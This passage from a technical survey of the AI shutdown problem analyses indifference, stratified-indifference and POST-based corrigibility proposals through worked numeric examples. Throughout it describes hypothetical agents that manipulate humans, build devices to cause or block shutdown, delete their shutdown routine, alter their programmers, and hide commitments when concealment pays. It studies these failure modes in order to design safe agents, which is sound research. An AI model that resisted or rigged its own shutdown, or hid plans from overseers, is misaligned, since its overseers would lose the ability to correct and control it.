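The agent in *Corrigibility* ranks the four actions by the column for UN without a press, so it chooses to alarm people and bet on no press. The agent always meets weak indifference, because an action that is better in both cases is better without a press. But it breaks the condition on bets. In an extreme example from Audere, a bet is sealed in a container that is opened long after the button has stopped mattering, so the bet can't affect the press. The bet creates one paperclip if nobody pressed the button and destroys a million if somebody did. The agent accepts the bet even if a press is almost certain. If a press is 90% likely, the agent loses about 900,000 paperclips on average (author's own calculation).

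If UN depends only on the bets, Karl's agent ranks the actions by the last column. It meets the condition on bets but breaks weak indifference. For example, it prefers alarming people and betting on a press to reassuring them and making the same bet, because once it has bet on a press, it wants one to happen. Yet reassuring them is better by 0.1 whether or not the button is pressed. Karl's formula removes the reason to build the arm, but letting the agent bet on its own shutdown gives it a reason to cause a shutdown (author's own application).

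If the bets depend on whether anybody presses the button, Armstrong's agent uses the last column, like Karl's agent. If they depend on whether the agent changes its goal, it uses the column for no press and accepts bad bets. It can also break both conditions at once. In the example with the bombs, suppose a press that takes effect leaves UN at 0, or −1 if the agent has manipulated the humans. Leaving the humans alone is then better by one unit whether or not the agent changes its goal, and manipulating them doesn't affect how likely that change is. Both conditions therefore favour leaving them alone, but the agent manipulates them (author's own calculation).

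The proof covers agents that use interventions, because it depends on what an agent prefers and not on how it calculates. The conditions also apply to agents that value US after a press, if UN and US are combined into one utility function. The fixed-weight agent then satisfies weak indifference and accepts bad bets, while the agent with no compensation violates weak indifference and rejects them (author's own inference).

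### Are the conditions worth having?

Each of the two conditions can require behaviour that the designers don't want, and weak indifference can even require an agent to manage the news. Suppose an arm already presses the button after half of all tails. UN then averages 500/75, or about 6.7, over the tosses without a press and 0 over those with one. For one unit of UN, the agent can replace this arm with one that presses after every tails and after 10 of every 50 heads. The averages become 10 − 1 = 9 without a press and 100/60 − 1, or about 0.7, with one. Both are higher, so weak indifference requires the agent to buy the new arm, although the average over all tosses falls from 5 to 4 (author's own calculation).

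Both averages can rise because the agent moves tosses between the groups. The tails it moves lower the average without a press but not the average with one, and the extra heads raise the average with a press. A commenter who doubted that indifference was desirable similarly argued that a shutdown can be evidence that things are going badly. An agent with accurate beliefs about that evidence has good reason to break weak indifference here.

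The condition on bets has critics too. One commenter imagined an agent that wants to make people more intelligent. It could carry out careful studies with human cooperation, or release a virus that makes people more intelligent but also makes them love the agent and never want to shut it down. If a button press is almost impossible either way and the virus works sooner, the condition requires the agent to prefer the virus, since it has the higher UN.

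Another commenter didn't want an agent with a shutdown button to plan to do well after a press, and would let it consider only the cases in which it stays switched on. Audere replied that such an agent would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody would press its button.

The proof also assumes that the agent's preferences don't form a cycle and that the conditions hold in every situation the agent might face, including one with four actions like those in the table. It may not apply to an agent that can't compare some pairs of options. An agent that never faces a choice like the one in the table may never reveal which condition it breaks, though Audere argues that somebody could always present it with one.

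The agent must also be able to influence the event. If a press is equally likely whatever the agent does, an ordinary UN-maximiser meets both conditions, since an action that is better both with and without a press is also better on average (author's own derivation). An unriggable button would therefore remove the conflict, but human programmers decide when to press a shutdown button, and agents can influence them.

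Audere leaves open whether the shutdown problem can be solved, and recommends looking for agents that break one or both conditions in limited ways, so that the loss stays within known bounds. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that support a related conclusion, that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so.

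## The lottery ticket and the choice humans would have made

Armstrong (2017), in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, looked for a replacement for his own rare-failure version because of how humans would react to a failed press. He wanted the agent to be indifferent between worlds where humans choose one goal and worlds where they choose another. (Comments on the post go back to August 2016, so the idea is older than the post's listed date.)

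His test case has two goals, u and v. Humans will choose one of them for the agent, with even odds. The agent also holds a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the agent can wait for the humans to choose and then spend the money to make the chosen goal worth 1. If the ticket loses, u is worth 0 and v is worth 0.5.

If the agent leaves the humans alone, it expects:

- 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 if they choose u
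- 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 if they choose v

The average is 0.325. But the agent can also force the humans to choose either goal, and without some form of indifference it would force them to choose v and get 0.55.

### Two kinds of compensation

One remedy is to compensate the agent, as in *Corrigibility*, with whatever makes v worth as much as u, where u is the normal utility. The agent then scores 0.1 if it leaves the humans alone. If it instead arranges for them to choose u when the ticket wins and v when it loses, they choose u only in worlds where u is worth 1. The compensation therefore raises v to 1 as well, and the agent scores 1.

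Armstrong also looked for a remedy that treats the two goals alike. He considered moving the values of both to a common average, weighted by how likely the humans are to choose each goal. But by the time they choose, one goal has a probability of almost 100%, so the average nearly equals that goal's value and the compensation is close to zero. He therefore compensates the agent after every action for any change in the odds relative to a default action, such as doing nothing.

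This stops the agent from gaining by simple persuasion. Suppose the agent talks the humans into choosing v 90% of the time. It then expects 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.505, and the compensation subtracts 0.18, which returns it to 0.325 (author's calculation).

It doesn't work against the scheme with the ticket. The humans then choose u 10% of the time, when it is worth 1, and v 90% of the time, when it is worth 0.5. Before compensation the agent expects 0.55. With the odds restored to one half each, it scores

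0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The agent receives an extra 0.2 because the probability of u has fallen by 40 percentage points and u now looks like the better goal. Fixed weights have the same flaw.

### The same end state by another route

Armstrong argues that nothing is wrong with the end state. Suppose an action makes u worth 1 and v worth 0.5, whichever goal the humans choose, and the chance that they choose u drops to 10% for reasons unrelated to the ticket. The figures are the same as in the manipulation, but the agent has done something useful, and the designers would want it to be indifferent to the change in the odds, so a score of 0.75 is correct.

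The difference is which worlds move from one goal to the other. The table shows what happens to 100 equally likely worlds under the manipulation (author's layout of Armstrong's figures).

| Ticket | Choice if the agent does nothing | Worlds | Choice after the manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | u | 5 | u |
| Wins | v | 5 | u |
| Loses | u | 45 | v |
| Loses | v | 45 | v |

After a loss, 45 worlds move from u to v, and after a win, 5 move from v to u. The compensation depends only on the net movement of 40 worlds from u to v. It credits the agent as if those 40 worlds were back under u and worth 1 each, which is the average value of u in the worlds where the humans still choose it. But the worlds that left u are all losing ones, in which u is worth 0.

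A reader of the post thought the probability moved the other way, from v to u. That would be right if the agent interfered only after a win and left the humans to choose freely after a loss, since they would then choose u 55% of the time. But the manipulation requires the agent to interfere in both cases. The reader also wanted to replace Armstrong's opening figure of 0.525 for v with 0.275. Both figures are correct, but 0.525 is the average value of v over all worlds, while 0.275 is the contribution to the agent's total of 0.325 from worlds where humans choose v (author's own reading).

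### Keeping each world under its original goal

Armstrong's solution, stratified indifference, reverses each movement separately. The agent values every world by the goal the humans would have chosen there if it had taken the default action. For an action a, the score is

P(u | default) × E_u[u; a] + P(v | default) × E_v[v; a]

P(u | default) is the chance that the humans choose u if the agent takes the default action. To calculate E_u, the agent supposes that it took the default action and that the humans chose u. It works out what this implies about everything its action can't affect, such as the ticket. Then it supposes that it takes action a instead, and calculates the value of u. It calculates E_v in the same way, with v in place of u.

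Taylor didn't see how the agent could leave out everything its action affects and then take an expectation of u, which its action does affect. Armstrong replied that u is just a utility function, so the agent can calculate the value of u in any world, whether or not the humans in that world choose u.

If the agent does nothing, the humans' choice is unrelated to the ticket. Supposing that they would have chosen u therefore leaves the chance of a win at 10%, and the manipulation gives u an expected value of 0.1, the same as before. The value of v falls from 0.55 to 0.5. In the 5 worlds where the ticket wins and the humans would have chosen v, they now choose u, so the agent spends the money on u and leaves v at 0.5. The total is

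0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3

This is less than 0.325, so the agent leaves the humans alone. The action that makes u worth 1 and v worth 0.5 whatever the humans choose still correctly scores 0.75, because u is worth 1 even in the worlds where they don't choose it.

### Sorting worlds by their values

Armstrong had first thought of grouping worlds by events such as the lottery result, but wasn't sure which events to use. His earlier version, *Corrigibility through stratified indifference*, groups them by the values that u and v would end up with under the default action. In the lottery there are three groups:

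| Value of u | Value of v | Share of worlds | Chance that humans choose u | Value after the manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |

Weighted by their shares, these come to 0.225 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.3, the same as before. (The formula in the post has a minus sign between the weighted values of u and v. It must be a plus, as it is in the post's own arithmetic.)

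A follow-up, *The non indifferent behaviour of stratified indifference*, describes a case where the earlier version didn't do what Armstrong intended. One random event determines whether the humans choose u or v, and another determines which goal is worth 1 and which is worth 0. If the agent does nothing, the two events are linked so that the humans always choose the goal worth 0, and the agent scores 0. The agent can reverse the link so that they always choose the goal worth 1.

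Armstrong assumes that the humans' choice comes first and that the agent then changes which goal is valuable. Every world stays under its original goal, which is now worth 1, so the agent scores 1. He calls this sensible because it is like waiting until the choice is clear and then pursuing the chosen goal. But he says it doesn't quite fit the idea of indifference.

The order matters, because the agent gains nothing if the values come first and it changes the choice. The humans again end up choosing the valuable goal, but the formula still scores each world by the goal they would have chosen without interference, which is worth 0 (author's own calculation). The formula rewards the agent for making the chosen goal easier to achieve, but not for making the humans choose an easier goal. The two events alone don't determine which of these is happening, so the designers also have to specify what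 the agent's action leaves unchanged.

### When the real choice no longer counts

A more accessible account, *Simplified explanation of stratification*, replaces the humans' choice with a sheet of paper on which they have written u or v. In an hour, the agent will read it to find out its goal. An ordinary agent would overwrite the paper with whichever goal is easier. The stratified agent values its actions by the goal that would have been on the paper if the agent had done nothing. Overwriting the paper therefore brings no benefit, and it can do harm because the agent's future self will pursue whatever is written there.

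The new text counts if the humans change their minds for their own reasons, because they would have rewritten the paper anyway, but not if they rewrite it because they have seen the agent behave badly. Armstrong would like the agent to accept changes that come from humans learning from its actions and to disregard those that come from manipulation, but he doubts that anyone can distinguish the two from cause and effect alone.

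A shutdown button is mostly useful in the situation that this rule excludes. Taylor pointed out that humans would probably not shut down an agent that did nothing. If inaction is the default, the chance of humans pressing the button is therefore close to zero, and US has almost no weight in the agent's score.

In the lottery example, the agent still switches to the goal humans actually choose. But its present self cares about the goal they would have chosen, so it has a reason to rewrite its future self. Suppose, as before, that honest work is worth 10 and leads humans to press the button 30% of the time, and that UN is 0 after a shutdown. If humans would never press the button on an idle agent, leaving the shutdown routine in place scores 0.7 × 10 = 7. Giving up one unit of UN to delete the routine scores 9, so the agent deletes it (author's own calculation). Armstrong acknowledges that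 the agent isn't stable when it can modify itself, though he says further compensation could make it stable. He also says it has "no particular desire" to preserve the mechanism by which humans set its goal.

Taylor then supposed that some humans are impatient and would shut down even an idle agent, while patient ones would not. The agent tries to learn which kind it faces, and shuts down only for the impatient kind. It treats a press of the shutdown button as evidence about the humans' patience, so it will sometimes ignore the press. Armstrong confirmed that this was what he meant.

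For example, suppose 5% of humans are impatient and always press the button. The other 95% are patient, but press it 20% of the time because the agent's project alarms them. In 1,000 cases, impatient humans press 50 times and patient ones 190 times, so after a press there is only a 21% chance that the humans are impatient. If carrying on is worth 10 under UN, shutting down is worth 10 under US, and the alternative is worth 0 in each case, the agent expects 7.9 from carrying on and 2.1 from shutting down. It therefore carries on, even though most presses come from people alarmed by its project (author's own figures).

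### Choosing the default

The default can be something the agent should never do. *Simplified explanation of stratification* gives the example of taking people apart to find out what they prefer. If the preferences found that way would clearly be against the procedure, the agent leaves people intact and tries to deduce what the result would have been. In the comments on that post, Armstrong says he usually thinks of the default as the agent turning itself off and doing nothing. He also suggests a default in which an outside cause stops anyone from switching the agent on, in case the agent reasons badly about its own hypothetical actions.

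Armstrong and O'Rourke later call this method the "policy counterfactual" and apply it to their concert robot, which hands out wristbands to everyone to sell more drinks. They make its reward depend on whether a visitor would have a wristband if the robot always checked for ID. Always checking is a poor policy, with an expected reward of −1, because the robot loses a point each time it asks and then serves drinks at random. But the robot only has to estimate whether a check would have shown the visitor to be an adult, without following that policy, and it now gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

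This works well because a visitor's age doesn't depend on what the robot does. But an agent's actions often affect whether humans want to shut it down. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the method is no use for giving humans real control over the agent, and recommend their causal counterfactual instead.

### Correcting the prior

Armstrong also tried to preserve the effect of the real choice by correcting the agent's prior, the probability it gives each goal before it learns which one is right. The agent starts with the ordinary prior. Before each action, it calculates how much the action would change the average probability of each goal, which Armstrong calls the "bias". It then adjusts its later probabilities to cancel this bias.

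Suppose u and v start at 50% each, and an action will leave the probability of u at either 70% or 50%, with equal chance. The average would rise to 60%, so the agent subtracts 10 percentage points from each result and uses 60% or 40% (author's own figures). It still learns from what it observes, but it can't raise or lower the average.

Sometimes this adjustment would give a probability above 100% or below 0. The agent then uses the closest possible probabilities that keep the average where it was. Armstrong's example is a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The agent has two possible reward functions, R0 and R1, at 50% each, and arranges for R0 to apply only if it wins. The corrected probabilities are:

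| Result | Chance | Weight on R0 | Weight on R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.000001 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss | 0.999999 | 0.4999995 | 0.5000005 |

The average weight on R0 is 0.000001 × 1 + 0.999999 × 0.4999995 = 0.5. The expected goal is still half R0 and half R1, as Armstrong says, but the agent pursues only R0 after a win and an almost equal mixture of the two after a loss.

Unlike the agent in the rare-failure version, this agent doesn't act as if anything unlikely were certain, so its bets are accurate. But dividing the expected goal differently can still bring it a small gain. With the 10% ticket, the manipulation puts all the weight on u after a win, which leaves 4/9 on u and 5/9 on v after a loss. The agent scores

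0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (4/9 × 0 + 5/9 × 0.5) = 0.35

Leaving the humans alone scores 0.325, so the agent still manipulates them, but it gains much less than under the earlier compensation. If the ticket had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, the gain would be about 0.00000025, compared with 0.5 when the agent is compensated for each change in the odds (author's own calculation).

Armstrong also mentions a simpler version that always adds the full correction, even if the weight on one goal becomes negative. With the 10% ticket, a win gives u a weight of 1.4 and v a weight of −0.4, and a loss gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The manipulation then scores 0.39 (author's own calculation).

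### Taylor's shutdown problem

Taylor asked how the correction would apply to a shutdown button. Armstrong answered that it would change nothing for actions that don't affect the chance of a press. For an action with a small effect, the agent would cancel the effect by slightly adjusting the weight on US after a press. He wasn't sure what would happen with several actions that had large effects.

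Taylor then tried to write down a simple case in which the agent should switch between making paperclips and shutting down, but couldn't, because the method needs two sets of probabilities and Taylor didn't know what they should be. Armstrong suggested assuming that the humans have already decided which command to give. The command then determines the final probabilities, so a shutdown command makes it certain that US is the right goal. The prior is the probability of each command if the agent follows some fixed policy, and the agent corrects the prior whenever it departs from that policy.

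This gives an awkward result in the coin example. If the fixed policy is to watch the toss, the programmers press at random in a fifth of cases, and shutdown earns 1, then US has an average weight of 0.2. Building the arm raises the chance of a press to 0.6. To keep the average at 0.2, the correction cuts the weight on US after any press from 1 to 1/3. The table shows the arm's results in 100 tosses (author's calculation).

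| Result | Tosses | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, no press | 40 | 10 |
| Heads, press | 10 | 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 1 = 7 |
| Tails, press | 50 | 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 |

The average is about 4.87, compared with 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 for watching. The agent still builds the arm, because shutting down is worth more than tails and the arm moves most of the weight on US to tails.

The lower weight after a press also affects whether the agent obeys. In the coin example, the agent still stops because shutting down doesn't reduce UN. But an agent with these weights would refuse to stop if stopping reduced UN by more than half the amount it raised US, even if the programmers had pressed the button themselves (author's own calculation).

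Armstrong acknowledges that accumulated bias can leave the agent with a different goal from the one the humans want. He expects this to discourage biasing actions, since the agent usually does better when the humans agree with its goal. The agent might also manipulate the humans into agreeing with it, but he argues that, on average, this would only undo its earlier manipulation.

### Influence without bias

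Armstrong had also argued, mistakenly, that tying the outcome to a specific quantum event in the rare-failure version left bias as the only way to affect it. Taylor objected in the discussion that an agent can influence a button without bias, for instance by building a robot that presses it on a coin flip, and that the agent can't influence the quantum event at all. Taylor asked him to name an event that an agent could influence only by biasing it. Armstrong conceded the mistake and corrected his proposal. The version that conditions on what humans actually do is biased and open to influence, while the rare-failure version is neither.

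Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, later developed this distinction formally. They imagine a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises, and who finds banking more rewarding. The child chooses which parent to ask. They consider three cases:

- If the parents always agree, the child can only discover the answer. Armstrong and colleagues call this process uninfluenceable.
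- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, asking either one gives banking a 50% chance. The process is unriggable, because the child can't change the average, but the choice of parent still determines the career whenever the parents disagree.
- If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the process is riggable, and the child simply picks a career.

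The corrected prior makes the process unriggable, but Armstrong and colleagues show with a chess example that this isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent earns 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it earns 1 if its side loses. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half whatever it does, so there is no bias to correct. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward.

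A stratified agent would refuse the reversal. If it would otherwise win half its games, it would score 0.5 by leaving the reward alone. It would score 0 after a reversal, because its future self would lose every game on purpose and the agent still values each game by the original reward (author's own calculation).

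## Agents that ignore how likely each shutdown time is

Compensation has to make shutting down and carrying on exactly equal in value. An agent that rates two outcomes as equal will prefer whichever one improves, even slightly. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, uses no compensation and proposes training agents never to prefer one time of shutdown to another, however good or bad the outcomes are.

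### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley calls each possible life of the agent a trajectory. Its length is the number of time steps before shutdown, and "never" counts as a length too. His condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), has two parts:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

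Here, an agent "prefers" one option to another if it always picks that option, and has no preference if it picks at random. An agent that wants paperclips always picks 5 paperclips over 4 if its life would be equally long either way, but it picks at random between a short life with 4 paperclips and a long one with 1,000 (author's own example).

Real actions lead to lotteries, which give each trajectory a probability. Thornley argues that a competent agent never rules out any length, so all its actions leave the same lengths possible and differ only in how likely they make each one. He extends POST to lotteries using three conditions that he expects competent agents to meet, including that their preferences never form a cycle. The agent then has preferences only between lotteries that make the same lengths possible.

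### From the condition to the rule

Thornley imagines an ice cream shop where a wheel picks the customer's flavour. A customer with no preference between the flavours won't bribe the shopkeeper to make one of them more likely. More generally, suppose lottery X is a mixture of several parts, and the agent has no preference between them. If each part of X is at least as good as the matching part of lottery Y, and at least one is better, the agent prefers X, regardless of how likely each part is in either lottery.

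If each part corresponds to a different length, this gives the rule Thornley calls Neutrality, under which the agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another. He illustrates it with an agent that can allow or resist a shutdown.

| Action | Chance of shutdown at step 2 | Paperclips if shutdown comes at step 2 | Paperclips if it comes at step 3 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
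| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists the shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because resisting leaves the agent with one fewer paperclip however long it ends up running.

Neutrality doesn't settle every choice. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now or invest and earn $3 later. Earning $1 now is better if shutdown comes early, and investing is better if it comes late. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, which tells the agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring the probability of each length. Let u_l(X_l) be the expected utility of lottery X given that the agent's life has length l. The agent always picks X over Y if

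Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l)

where both sums run over the same finite set of possible lengths. The derivation needs four more conditions:

- Within each length, the agent's preferences follow the standard axioms of expected utility theory.
- Utilities at different lengths share a scale. An extra dollar in a short life counts the same as one in a long life if the agent is indifferent between a 50–50 lottery over the two lengths that adds the dollar to the short life and one that adds it to the long life.
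- The agent's preferences are transitive.
- Swapping part of a lottery for another part that the agent likes equally, with the same probabilities of each length, leaves the agent indifferent.

The proof turns a comparison that Neutrality can't settle into one that it can. Suppose X is worth 1 in the short life and 6 in the long one, while Y is worth 3 in the short life and 2 in the long one. The agent prefers X to a slightly worse lottery worth 1 and 5.5. Moving 2.5 units from that lottery's long life to its short one makes it worth 3.5 and 3. If both lengths are equally likely, the shared scale makes the agent indifferent to this move. The new lottery is better than Y at both lengths, so by transitivity the agent prefers X to Y (author's own figures).

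Such an agent behaves as if it were certain that it can't affect when it will shut down, even if it knows that it can. Thornley considers this an advantage over Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, which act as if they would never shut down and so make long-term investments even when a shutdown is close.

### The coin example with two lengths

Neutrality+ ignores how likely each length is, but it still averages over the cases that have that length. It is similar to using fixed weights for pressed and unpressed cases, and an agent can exploit it in the same way.

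In the coin example, let the two lengths be "shutdown" and "no shutdown", with random presses in a fifth of cases as before. If the agent watches the toss, each length averages 5, so its total is 10. If it builds the arm, the average is 10 without a shutdown and 100/60 with one. The total is

10 + 100/60 ≈ 11.67

so the agent builds the arm (author's own calculation). Moving the tails into the shutdown cases lowers the average there by 3.33 but raises the other average by 5.

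Without the random presses, only the arm would ever press the button, so watching would leave just one possible length and Neutrality+ wouldn't apply.

### What Thornley concedes

Thornley acknowledges that Neutrality+ gives agents a reason to manage the news, even if they follow causal decision theory. In his example, an agent earns money for its user and will soon see a coin toss. After bad news, it will earn nothing more before shutting down at step 4. After good news, it will probably have to shut down at step 3, but will earn another $3 if it survives until step 4. Before the toss, it can build a robot that resists shutdown on its behalf after good news. (As written, the robot acts after heads, which is the bad news. He must mean tails.)

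| Result | Total earned | Chance without the robot | Chance with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news, shutdown at step 4 | $2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good news, shutdown at step 3 | $2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Good news, shutdown at step 4 | $5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Runs that end at step 3 are worth $2 with or without the robot. Runs that end at step 4 are worth an average of $2.50 without the robot and $3.33 with it, so the agent builds the robot. Here the agent prevents shutdowns after good news, whereas in the coin example it caused them after bad news.

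If the agent waits until it has seen the good news, it won't resist, because resisting would then leave it worse off at every length and there would be no bad cases left to dilute. The agent's preferences before and after the news therefore conflict, which violates independence, a standard axiom. Thornley recognises that this might lead an agent to rewrite its own preferences so that it would resist later.

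### Why he expects little trouble

His first answer is that the agent has to bind itself in advance, which uses up resources. The agent loses those resources at every length but gains only at some. If the robot costs $1, the averages fall to $1 and $2.33, for a total of $3.33. Without the robot the total is $4.50, so the agent doesn't build it. The break-even price is about 42 cents (author's own calculation).

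He also argues that the agent won't pay to conceal what it is doing. Suppose an obvious robot costs 20 cents and a hidden one costs 25 (author's own figures), and humans who notice the obvious one will almost certainly shut the agent down at once. The agent still chooses the obvious robot because it saves 5 cents no matter when shutdown happens. Being caught only makes an early shutdown more likely, and the agent ignores that. Humans can then see the robot and stop the agent.

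That leaves commitments that take few resources and are hidden. Thornley expects these to be fairly harmless, because the agent would probably commit to shutting itself down immediately after any news except the very best. This would bring it close to its highest possible score, so also committing to resist shutdown after the best news would add little. He gives similar answers to the worry about agents that rewrite their preferences.

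In the coin example, the agent does gain by pressing more often. Suppose the arm presses the button every time except after one of every 50 heads. The average without a shutdown is still 10, and 49 of the 99 shutdowns now follow heads, for a total of 14.95. But the agent gets the same total by blocking every press except one that follows heads, which prevents nearly all shutdowns (author's own calculation). In Thornley's example, this second plan has no advantage because every life that ends early is worth $2. Where early shutdowns vary in value too, his prediction depends on the harmless plan, pressing more often, taking less effort. It often will, since pressing a button is usually easier than stopping everyone else from pressing it.

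### Whether the answers hold in the earlier cases

How large a loss deters an agent depends on how the designers scale its utilities. Thornley explains that they can make the agent act as if the possible lengths of its life had any probabilities they like. For example, to make it treat a short life as half as likely as a long one, they train it to value an extra $1 in the short life as much as an extra 50 cents in the long one. An agent that gives early shutdown a lot of weight will neglect long-term work, so designers who want a useful agent have a reason to keep that weight small.

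The table applies this to the arm and to the earlier commitment to wreck a building after tails. Wrecking the building is a loss of 50 and makes humans press the button every time. The last two columns are weighted averages of the two columns before them (author's own calculation).

| First action | Average with a shutdown | Average without one | Score with equal weights | Score with 5% on shutdown |
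|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Build a free arm | 1.67 | 10 | 5.83 | 9.58 |
| Build an arm that costs 4 | −2.33 | 6 | 1.83 | 5.58 |
| Commit to wrecking a building | −40 | 10 | −15 | 7.5 |

With equal weights, Thornley's first answer works well. The agent gives up at most 0.83 for the arm and refuses to wreck anything. With only 5% of the weight on shutdown, it gives up 4 for the arm and, if it can't reach the button, commits to the wreck. The low weight on shutdown makes the agent useful, but it also makes the agent care less about what happens in the cases it moves into the shutdown group.

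Higher stakes also weaken the deterrent. If the good outcome is worth 1,000 and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening, an agent with equal weights will give up almost 500 in value for an arm that presses after every loss (author's own calculation).

The agent won't use resources to hide its commitment. This openness helps with a mechanical arm, which programmers can notice and remove. It helps less with a commitment to wreck a building, because a commitment that exists only as a line in the agent's own code may go unnoticed even if the agent does nothing to hide it. Humans would then learn of it when the building came down. The agent has no reason to avoid being noticed at that point, because its plan requires humans to respond.

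The hardest case for Thornley's answer is the agent that changes its programmers so that they no longer press the button after good news. Suppose again that the agent has a 10% chance of a discovery worth 100, which would horrify the programmers into pressing the button, and that its work is otherwise worth 10. The programmers also press at random in a tenth of the other cases. A life that ends in a shutdown is always worth 5. With equal weights, the agent scores 7.5 if it leaves the programmers alone and 12 if it changes them, so it would give up to 4.5 to change them (author's own figures).

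Here the agent can benefit from concealment even when it lowers the agent's score. Programmers who notice that the agent is trying to influence them may stop listening and let it carry on working. If an obvious attempt takes 1 point off the agent's score and fails for this reason, the agent scores 6.5. If a hidden attempt takes off 2 points and succeeds, it scores 10, so the agent hides what it is doing (author's own calculation). Thornley's argument holds when detection leads to shutdown, but not when detection only makes the plan fail.

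A reader of Thornley's proposal raised a similar worry about an agent that builds a drone to kill a person in its way and hides the drone so that nobody destroys it. Thornley replied that hiding the drone would help only if humans were likely to attack it without shutting down the agent, which he considered implausible. His reply seems reasonable for a killer drone but less so for persuasion, which people often notice and ignore without shutting down the agent.

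### Other objections

How long an agent survives can also be evidence about its abilities. Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt suggested such cases to Thornley. An agent that resists shutdown and survives may conclude that it is powerful, and therefore expect to make 10 paperclips at the next step instead of 2. Under Neutrality+, resisting then scores 0 + 10 = 10, while allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent resists (author's own calculation).

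Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist shutdown would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore put very little effort into resisting and would hardly ever succeed. In his example, resisting raises the agent's chance of surviving the next step from 10% to 10.01%. He also expects the effect to fade as the agent learns more about its power and how humans respond.

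Thornley accepts that neutral agents can be reckless. In one of his examples, an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it survives. Stealing makes an early shutdown 99% likely, but the agent steals because doing so pays $1 more for each possible shutdown time. Thornley replies that humans can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft. This is less dependable if the agent has managed the news by preventing presses of the shutdown button, because its robot or its altered programmers may block the shutdown (author's own inference).

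Another criticism, from Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), is that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they make models less capable. Thorstad counts work by Thornley and colleagues among these solutions, and thinks that whether the loss of capability is worth accepting depends on how much agents would really resist shutdown. He also drops the requirement that an agent must not cause its own shutdown, because he doesn't assume that encouraging a shutdown is bad when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. The arm in the coin example is different, since it stops a useful agent after ordinary bad luck.

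Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents to choose at random between lives of different lengths. They gave the agents a lower reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, and prevented them from observing or remembering their earlier choices. Thornley says the method works in these simple settings. He uses worked examples to discuss managing the news, and reports no test of whether a trained agent would build something like the arm or the robot.

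### Nayebi's guarantees

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper by Nayebi, makes a broader claim. Nayebi gives an agent five separate utility functions, which reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing the task. Their weights prevent the task from overriding the others. The theorems cover the requirement that an agent must not cause a press of its own button, but none of them is about presses tied to bad news. One suggested measure of side effects penalises any change in the overall chance of a shutdown compared with doing nothing. If programmers press at random half the time, and a device moves all those presses to tails, the overall chance stays at one half and this measure gives no penalty. The agent would still need human approval to build the device, and it has no motive of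 the kind found in *Corrigibility*, because its task reward includes no compensation and weights every case by its real probability (author's own application).
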